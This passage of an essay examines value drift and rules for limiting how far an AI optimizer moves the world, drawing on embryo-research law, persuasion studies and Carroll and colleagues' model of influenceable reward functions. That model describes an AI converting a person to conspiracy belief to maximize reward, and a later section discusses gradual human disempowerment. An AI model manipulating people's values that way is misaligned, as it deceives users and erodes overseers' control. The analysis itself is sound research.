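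Fifteen years is probably too short, because all three cases ended in broad acceptance of something and questions that remain unsettled were left out. A doctor would likewise underestimate how long patients survive by counting only those who had already died. In 1975, 54 percent of Americans told Gallup that abortion should be legal only under certain circumstances, and in 2024 about half still said so. In between, the Supreme Court upheld a constitutional right to abortion for decades and then abolished it. Nobody can assign an L to that question yet, or to the inherited gene editing that a Chinese scientist first carried out on babies in 2018. The acceptance recorded in polls and laws may also mean only that people have got used to something.

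The three cases also arose separately, in a world that otherwise stayed familiar. People deciding about IVF could rely on what they already thought about families and medicine. If those ideas had been changing at the same time, IVF would have been harder to judge.

A single settled range is a simplification. Nickel describes a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who finds a second life on the internet, which has its own values, such as open access. He keeps all his earlier values, and his parents don't understand computers, so at first there is nothing to argue about. Conflict arises later, when people outside that world encounter its values. In such cases, judgments start to settle only some time after the technology arrives. People disliked the permanent storage of their photos and posts before they had a name for what they wanted, the "right to be forgotten". Nickel adds that when a technology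 changes different groups' values in different ways, the groups can reach a stalemate, in which case there may be no L at all.

### When the optimizer also changes the values

So far, the optimizer has affected only v, but it could also affect u by changing what people approve of. If its designers measure settled judgment by approval, they could not tell persuasion from a real widening of the settled range.

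Dearnaley illustrates this feedback with a comparison to a weather vane on a self-driving car. He most fears that values will wander randomly, but he thinks they might also run away in one direction, as when people compete to be holier than each other, or behave like the weather, which is unpredictable from week to week but stays within the limits of the climate.

The strength of the feedback matters a great deal. Suppose an outside event shifts people's values by 1 unit, and each response by the AI shifts them further, by k times the previous shift. If k is 0.5, the shifts add up to 2 units, and if k is 0.9, they add up to 10. If k is 1.1, the total grows without limit and passes 1,000 units within 50 rounds. An AI that slightly amplifies changes in values is therefore far more dangerous than one that slightly dampens them.

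*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem mathematically. Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, a person can be in different cognitive states, each with its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person between them.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially opposes this and values the first showing at −100. That showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. If the AI maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment, it breaks even after two showings and comes out ahead from the third. It therefore converts him against his original wishes, and he ends up satisfied.

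Scoring everything by Bob's first reward function protects him if he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories. If he starts out believing them, the AI will keep him believing, and will restore his belief if he somehow loses it. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences may not help either, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

Even serving a person's starting values can lead them to a life they would reject. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him writing even though he is miserable.

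Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such an AI.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in the starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their values further |
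| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step | Still favours influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set of values | Someone has to choose the values |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

The initial reward works like a fixed baseline, the real-time reward works like a baseline that moves with the agent, and the natural shifts reward works like the inaction baseline. The difficulties these baselines have with objects such as vases also arise with people's values. Dearnaley also doubts that anyone could apply the natural shifts idea to a whole society, because once AI is part of everything people do, it makes little sense to ask how their values would have developed in the same society without it.

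Planning only a short way ahead is not a reliable safeguard. A shortsighted AI has less opportunity and less reason to change people, but it may still show them clickbait that gets an immediate click and later erodes their trust. With a long enough horizon, real-time reward makes changing a person worthwhile whenever the changed person would be even slightly more satisfied on average. Carroll and colleagues proved this for cases with two reward functions where the change is permanent.

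ParetoUD, the last of the eight, allows influence only if every possible self likes the result at least as much as inaction. It is the most attractive of these rules for anyone worried about drift, but a single dissenting self can block any change, and selves as different as pacifist Gandhi and murderous Gandhi would agree on very little.

These are toy examples, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every reward function. They think this strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge of what people want. They also show that the same mathematics can describe good or bad influence, depending on the story attached to it. Deciding which changes are legitimate therefore requires something outside the model, such as Ammann's questions about how the change came about. Still, they are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends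 and children whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### How far AI moves opinion

Persuasion is only one way AI can change values, but researchers can measure it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain discuss policy questions, typically for 14 minutes, with AI systems or with human persuaders, including four world debating champions. The AI systems moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite debaters and 7 for professional canvassers. In a separate test with real money, an AI raised donations to charity by 21 pence in the pound, more than three times as much as canvassers did.

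The AI's advantage came mostly from writing more, and faster. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accuracy mattered much less, since inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

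Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This return toward the starting point is what makes resistance to drift effective.

The study most relevant to slow influence found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard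 deviations, or 21 points.

This is good news about the short term, and it fits Karthik Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects found in experiments have not shown up outside them. Velez and colleagues conclude that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. But a small effect over eight weeks is the kind of step this argument is about. If the same push continued for ten years without its effect fading, it would add up to about 2.2 standard deviations, a very large change. The follow-up in Hackenburg and colleagues' study suggests that fading probably prevents this, though nobody has run the ten-year experiment.

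The chatbot also argued against opinions people already held on a familiar kind of issue. People may resist less where they have no settled judgment. They would also have less reason to resist an AI that serves their current values, because it would usually push in a direction they like. Neither study measures what happens when an AI changes people's circumstances, as the contraceptive pill did, and leaves them to adjust their own values.

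### Whether AI could speed up sound reflection

AI might instead help judgments settle faster. It could show people how the present differs from the starting state, raise the best objections to their views, and help them work out the consequences of a choice before they make it. If this shortened L, the world could change faster without people's judgments falling further behind.

The best evidence that AI can improve judgment comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. People tend to believe a conspiracy theory less after discussing it with an AI that argues against it. *Just the Facts* (2026) removed possible causes of this effect one at a time. Cutting the number of factual claims by a third, presenting the conversation as a debate, and telling people that the AI would try to persuade them all made no detectable difference. Only removing all the facts clearly weakened the effect.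 People were apparently responding to evidence, as they should when reaching a settled judgment.

AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and it was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted it more.

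But corrections reversed the damage, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Whether AI helps people reflect may therefore depend more on its developers than on its users. Disclosing the AI's purpose can also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people a chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions beforehand reduced its influence on all 60 policy issues tested, while a simpler label did little. This disclosure, unlike the warning in the conspiracy study, told people which conclusion the chatbot was supposed to reach.

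People can become better informed without becoming more settled in their judgments. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI about housing, immigration and the economy made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone more confident, even when the AI tried to. Doubt can prompt reflection, but if AI raises doubts faster than people resolve them, L will rise.

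Conspiracy theories are also an easier test than most moral questions, because there are facts that count against them. These experiments show that AI can correct beliefs within minutes, but not that it can help people decide whether a copied brain with missing memories is still the same person, where learning more facts may not reduce disagreement.

Some of the delay also comes from waiting for experience that argument can't replace. In 1978, discussion could not have established whether children conceived through IVF would grow up healthy, because the first had only just been born. Suppose that 5 of the 15 years in L are spent waiting for such experience, and that AI eliminates the other 10. People would then settle questions three times as fast. But if AI also made new questions arise ten times as often, the number of unsettled questions would still more than triple.

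## Limits on the total distance and what they cost

If AI raises new questions faster than it helps people settle old ones, people can still limit how far or how fast an optimizer moves the world. Several rules would do this, each by making one premise of the argument about small steps false. But each rule also blocks some good changes or can be evaded.

### Capping displacement

The most direct rule keeps the cap c on step size and adds a second cap, D, on the distance from the start:

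d(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) ≤ c and d(s₀, sₜ) ≤ D

This makes premise 2 false, because the second baseline never moves. If c is 1 and D is 20, an optimizer that moves in a straight line can go no farther after 20 steps. It can keep changing things, but only within 20 units of the starting state.

Such a cap also stops changes that people would welcome. Suppose people have settled judgments about changes of up to 200 units toward better medicine, but only up to 20 units toward altered minds. A single cap has to be 20 units to keep the world inside the settled range, so people give up nine-tenths of the medical progress they could have judged well. Separate caps for different kinds of change would block less of this progress. Lindner and colleagues mention a method in which an AI asks a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change. This works for objects such as vases, but not for features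 about which the overseer has no settled judgment.

The cap also counts changes made by others against the optimizer. If others move the world 15 units in some direction, the optimizer has only 5 of its 20 units left. If they move it 25 units, the optimizer has broken the rule without doing anything, and it can comply again only by interfering to move the world back.

Designers could count only the optimizer's own effects by comparing the world with one in which it never acted. This comparison gives the optimizer a reason to offset its effects. Lindner and colleagues also point out that small disturbances grow in a chaotic system, so a robot that drives across a car park may alter the weather weeks later. Eventually the world with the robot differs greatly from the world without it, whatever the robot does. Designers then have to forbid almost everything or loosen the limit until it no longer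 distinguishes a changed forecast from a hurricane. The problem is worse for an AI that predicts well, because it foresees more of each action's consequences. Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, since even a coarse description would include differences in the weather.

### A budget for the whole journey

A second rule gives the optimizer a lifetime budget B for path length:

d(s₀, s₁) + d(s₁, s₂) + … + d(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ≤ B

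If the total length of all steps is limited to B, the world ends up within B of where it began, because displacement is never more than path length. Premise 3 is false under this limit, since only a limited number of full-size steps fit within B. Applying the limit requires a running total of the distance moved, but no record of the starting state.

But the total includes movement that cancels out. A machine that moves something one unit every morning and puts it back every evening uses 2 units a day, so it exhausts a budget of 1,000 in 500 days and leaves the world as it was. Undoing a mistake uses as much of the budget as making it, so an optimizer that discovers an error late may have no budget left to repair it. Designers could subtract any movement back towards the start, but the total would then equal the displacement from the start, making the rule the same as the first one.

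Someone also has to choose B and decide how to divide it over time. If an endless series of generations each received an equal share of a finite budget, every share would be zero. An allowance that halved with each generation would never run out, and its total would never exceed twice the first share, but the tenth generation would get only about 0.2 percent of what the first one had. The people who set the budget belong to the first generation. Their successors will be tempted to grant a new budget when the old one runs out, and if they always do, the total has no limit.

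If each optimizer has its own budget, the total distance they can move the world grows with their number. Each new version of a product might start with a full budget, and a system that had used up its own could hand the work to one that hadn't. A shared budget would close these loopholes, but companies might race to use it. Before 1995, boats in Alaska's halibut fishery competed for one shared quota, and the season shrank to a few days a year as crews rushed to catch their part of it. Companies sharing a budget would have the same reason to hurry, which would be especially harmful if people's judgments settle slowly. The fishery's race ended when boat owners got individual quotas. Doing the same here would require an authority that could track everyone's steps and divide the budget among them.

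### A baseline that lags behind

A baseline can also follow the world slowly. Suppose it closes a fraction a of the gap at each step, and the optimizer must stay within c of it:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + a(sₜ − bₜ), with d(sₜ, bₜ) ≤ c

With a = 0 the baseline is fixed, and with a = 1 it is the state just before the latest step. For values in between, the rule limits speed but not total distance. The optimizer can move c units ahead of the baseline and then advance only as fast as the baseline does, which is a × c per step. If a is 0.05 and c is 2, that is 0.1 units per step, so after 1,000 steps the world is about 102 units from the start and still moving.

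A speed limit may be enough, because the argument also depends on premise 5, that the range of settled judgments widens too slowly. If that range widens by at least 0.1 units per step, the world never gets far beyond it. The rule is also less restrictive than a fixed cap. When somebody else changes the world, half the resulting gap has closed after 14 steps, so the change doesn't count against the optimizer forever.

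This baseline's weakness is that it moves whether or not anyone has judged the changes. When the world moves 0.1 units per step, the baseline trails it by 20 steps, or 2 units. If people need 40 steps to reach a judgment, the unsettled stretch is 4 units long instead of 2, and the rule has no check for this. After 100 steps, the starting state accounts for only 0.6 percent of the baseline, so a lagging baseline resembles habituation.

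The two settings are not interchangeable either. With a = 0.01 and c = 10, the long-run speed is again 0.1 units per step, but the optimizer may jump 10 units at the start. To limit jumps as well as drift, designers would need a separate cap on the size of each step.

### Giving earlier judges a say

Instead of measuring distance, designers could allow a change in values only if people with the original values would accept everything it led to. This denies premise 2 in another way, because the standard of judgment stays fixed while the world changes. The obvious drawback, as with the committed racist, is that the rule also protects bad starting values.

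A veto has smaller drawbacks if it covers very little. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy, and leaves almost everything else to later voters. It also provides for the German people to replace it with a new constitution.

A commenter on Armstrong's post about his seven selves proposed a compromise in which an AI may act only on values within two or three revisions of a person's own. Starting from Armstrong 1, two revisions lead to Armstrong 3, who cares equally about all sentient creatures, and three lead to Armstrong 4, who includes all living things. The number of revisions matters less than their size, because one large revision can change a person's values more than six small ones. The commenter would also let the person raise the limit later if they approved of doing so under their revised values. But if Armstrong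 4 may grant himself three more revisions, the process reaches Armstrong 7, who ends all life.

Demski's work on recursive quantilizers suggests a stopping rule. The process may continue only if each new stage improves on all the earlier ones, perhaps on several measures at once, such as the quality of a system's answers and the safety of its reasoning. If no candidate passes, the process ends, so premise 3 does not hold under this rule.

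This rule would save the self-torturer, because he would have to prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0, and he doesn't. If he likes 150 better than 200, he never reaches 200. The rule helps Gandhi less. The latest Gandhi may well rank himself above every earlier version, so if he makes the comparison, the process continues. Having the first Gandhi make it just gives the original standpoint a veto.

The process may also run for a very long time. If candidates came at random from one fixed pool, the chance that the nth was the best so far would be 1/n. A thousand candidates would bring about seven improvements and a million about 14, so improvements would become rarer but never stop. An optimizer that searched near its current best would find them much more often. Some apparent improvements would not be real. A system can rank first because it is good or because it is overrated, and having more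 candidates makes it more likely that one has a large error in its favour.

### Judging first, and drawing a line in advance

People could keep a fixed baseline and reset it only after judging the new state. The optimizer must then stay within D of the last state people judged. Premise 5 then fails, because the world can't move further until the range of settled judgments widens. If each judgment takes 15 years and D is 20 units, the world moves at most about 1.3 units a year on average.

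The rule depends on whoever declares that a judgment has settled. A refusal usually lasts until the next request, but an approval may be permanent. Suppose reviewers consider the same unsound change every year, with a 10 percent chance of approving it each time. The chance that they approve it within ten years is about 65 percent. A fair version of the rule would make it as easy to reopen an approval as a refusal.

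Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* recommends committing to a line before taking the first step. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who can't talk to each other may still coordinate on an option that stands out, such as meeting at noon at the main station. A **Schelling fence** is a point on a slippery slope that stands out in this way and that people commit to defend. Gandhi could defend his limit of five pills by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend and telling the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

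Alexander's more everyday example is a computer game. He wants to stop at midnight, but at midnight another ten minutes seems worthwhile, and at 12:10 it does again. If he commits to midnight beforehand, playing past it means giving up the only limit he is likely to respect and probably playing all night, and fear of that makes him stop. A limit of 12:10 would be much harder for him to defend, because 12:10 looks no different from 12:20.

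Premise 3 fails if there is a fence, because the steps end at the line. People can use a fence without measuring distance or agreeing on why the line matters. But a fence also forbids harmless steps just beyond the line, and once people have moved it, they have less reason to expect the next one to hold. An exception doesn't always destroy the fence, though. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and Alexander thinks tradition may have turned that exception to free speech into a stable line.

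### The 14-day limit

The law on embryo research has tested both of these rules. Scientists may study a human embryo in the laboratory for 14 days after fertilization and must then stop. The idea dates from 1979, and Scientific American counts at least a dozen countries that have made it law. In Britain it came from Mary Warnock's committee. The government set out the committee's main recommendations in Parliament in July 1984, including that research should need a licence and end by the fourteenth day (Hansard, 1984).

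At about 14 days, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears in the human embryo. The embryo has no nervous system that could feel pain before then, and it can no longer split into twins afterwards. BioNews' *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* recounts a talk in which Warnock explained that she wanted a number of days instead of a stage of development because a number was clear and inspectors could check it. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

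The committee could have drawn the line later than day 14. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists thought 17 days might be suitable, and the central nervous system begins to form at around day 22 or 23. In his introduction to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), Jonathan Montgomery, the council's former chair, explains that the regulator weighs the benefits of each project before day 14. After that, no benefit is large enough to permit the research, and only Parliament can change the limit. Members of Parliament could agree on 14 days for different and even incompatible reasons, which is how a Schelling fence is supposed to work.

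Parliament passed the law in 1990, after members chose between this rule and a ban on all embryo research. Warnock said the six years since her report had given the public time to get used to the idea. People can get used to something without judging it, but these were also years of open argument, and the opponents lost a vote they could have won. People judged this technology more carefully than most before they accepted it.

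#### How long the line held

At first, the 14-day limit did not restrict scientists, because they could keep embryos alive for only about a week. In 2016 researchers reported growing them for almost two weeks, and calls to reconsider the limit followed within months. Critics told the Nuffield Council on Bioethics that this was a typical slippery slope, in which people remove a restriction as soon as it begins to restrict anything. British laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, not because the embryos would die, according to a 2026 briefing from the council. The legal limit has therefore held for ten years in which it restricted research. Those years are better evidence of how well such a limit withstands pressure than the first 26 years after the British law.

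The professional limit ended sooner. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) writes guidelines that matter most in countries without a law on the subject. The 2016 edition ruled out research beyond 14 days, but the 2021 edition dropped that prohibition and put no other limit in its place. Johnston, Baylis and Greely, who disagree about the ethics of embryo research, all objected to this change in *ISSCR* (2021), a letter to the journal Nature.

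The society did call for "public conversations" about the science and the ethics, according to Progress Educational Trust's *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines allow for possibility of extending*. Under the guidelines, longer experiments would need broad public support and then a specialized review. Robin Lovell-Badge, who led the revision, told Scientific American that he expected reviews to be tougher the longer a researcher wanted to grow an embryo.

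But the society removed its own limit before the conversations took place. Françoise Baylis, one of the letter's signatories, wrote for the Royal Society of Canada that there was no legitimate reason to remove the limit first, and that the public might equally well discuss a shorter one. Her point about order matters for any rule that resets a baseline after judgment, because once a prohibition is gone, people who want it back have to argue for a change instead of defending an existing rule. Four Japanese researchers warned that the public might see the removal as a broken promise, according to their institute at Kyoto University (ASHBi, 2021).

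#### From 14 days to 28

The current proposals would double the 14-day limit on human embryo research to 28 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended this in *The 14-day rule in the Dutch Embryo Act* (2023). Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended the same extension in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

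The Dutch report shows that the present limit keeps scientists from studying embryos in the laboratory during the third and fourth weeks, when the heart and the spinal cord begin to form. Errors in that period cause common birth defects, including spina bifida, but scientists know almost nothing about human embryos at this age. After 28 days they can study tissue from abortions, so they have less need for embryos in the laboratory.

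This is a good reason for choosing 28 days over 40, but it is a different kind of reason from the one for 14. The Health Council holds that the embryo's moral status gives no reason to choose any particular day before a late stage of development, such as when the capacity for pain arises. Its limit depends on what scientists can learn by other means, which will change with technology. The council accepts this, and says people may need to discuss the limit again if it is once more found to restrict valuable research, or if opinion changes. Around 2016, by contrast, BioEdge reported a promise that a British limit of 28 days would be "an inflexible barrier".

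If every revision doubled the limit, four would take it from 14 days to 224, most of the way to birth. Nobody proposes this, and the council's own argument would rule it out, because the capacity for pain arises before then. The calculation shows only that reconsidering a limit whenever it becomes inconvenient has no built-in stopping point. That has to come from a judgment such as the one about pain, and people would have to keep to that judgment even when research beyond the limit looked valuable.

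Warnock thought it was too early to extend the limit. She wanted scientists to study the second week first, now that they could, and the public to have time to understand the research. The HFEA acknowledged this argument in its recommendation but decided that the case for extension was stronger.

Both countries are at least consulting people before they change the law. In Britain, 70 members of the public spent 15 hours discussing the question with scientists, ethicists and people who had donated embryos. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports that most favoured extending or modifying the rule. A research programme on human development paid for the exercise, which is a reason to want a second one. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced a larger meeting of more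 than 100 people. The Dutch cabinet will not respond to the 28-day proposal until after a public dialogue planned for 2027, according to BioNews' *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads*. Consulting the public first is close to the rule of judging first and resetting the limit afterwards, although a consultation that only ever considers longer limits would also be consistent with steady drift.

Other limits on embryo research are loosening. Dutch law has banned creating embryos for research since 2002, and lawmakers called the ban temporary at the time. In November 2026 the Dutch senate voted 38 to 35 to end it, as Darroch (2026) reported in *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*. One senator who voted against the change warned of "a sliding scale". The 14-day limit still applies to these embryos, but scientists will be able to do more within it.

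Science has also made it less clear what counts as an embryo, which the 14-day limit depends on. Researchers can now assemble stem cells into structures that develop much like embryos. These structures don't come from fertilized eggs, so there is no day of fertilization to count from. The Dutch Health Council would treat the most complete ones as embryos and stop them at the equivalent stage of development, which gives up some of the clarity that Warnock wanted. A bill before the Dutch senate would cover a structure if scientists could reasonably expect it to develop as an embryo does, a test that, unlike counting days, only specialists can apply.

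### Whether people can keep the power to hold a line

Each of these rules needs someone who can enforce it. The British limit works because laboratories need licences and a scientist who ignores the limit commits a crime. An optimizer could obey every rule while people slowly lost the ability to enforce any of them.

In one of Alexander's examples, a country that lets its government monitor all calls and messages may find after a military coup that nobody can organize resistance in secret. In another, 49 percent of a population are atheists who hate religion, and the rest belong to 51 small religions with 1 percent each. The religious majority can block any ban if it votes together, but each religion dislikes some of the others, and together they let the government ban three. Each ban affects only 1 percent of the population, but after the third, the remaining 48 percent can no longer outvote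 the atheists or prevent further bans.

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could weaken humanity's position in this way without seizing power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where they have no vote. As AI does more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. The losses reinforce each other, since companies that depend less on people can use their wealth to shape laws and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

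One reply is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see this coming. They could ask where a trend was leading, and get help with voting, bargaining and organizing. In most of the earlier examples, small steps are dangerous because people don't notice where they lead, and advisers would remove much of that danger. They would help less with competition. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't, even if the owners of both would prefer not to have to choose between human control and staying competitive.

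Critics can also point out that people can have political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and human officials count their votes and pay their pensions. It is uncertain whether voting would protect people who had no other leverage, because no large society has tried relying on voting alone.

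Competition already puts pressure on the 14-day limit. In BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*, the Nuffield Council's director warns that Britain risks "falling behind" if its rules don't keep up with science. Baylis feared that countries without laws would become havens for research that others forbid. Parliament could still keep the limit, but each country that extends its own makes that harder.

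Suppose every step takes away 1 percent of people's remaining power to refuse the next one, and a refusal succeeds only while they have at least half of the power they started with. They can still stop the process after the 68th step but not after the 69th, even though the 69th looks no different from the one before. People who wait for a clearly unacceptable step before refusing may no longer be able to refuse when it comes.

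A fixed baseline would restrict less here than it would for the world as a whole, because people could let medicine, cities and customs change and cap only the loss of their own ability to say no. They would need a way to measure that loss. A government might switch off a major AI system for one day each year and check that hospitals still treat patients and shops still have food. The more the country depended on the system, the more disruptive the test would be, which would give officials a reason to cut it to half a day and later replace it with a simulation.
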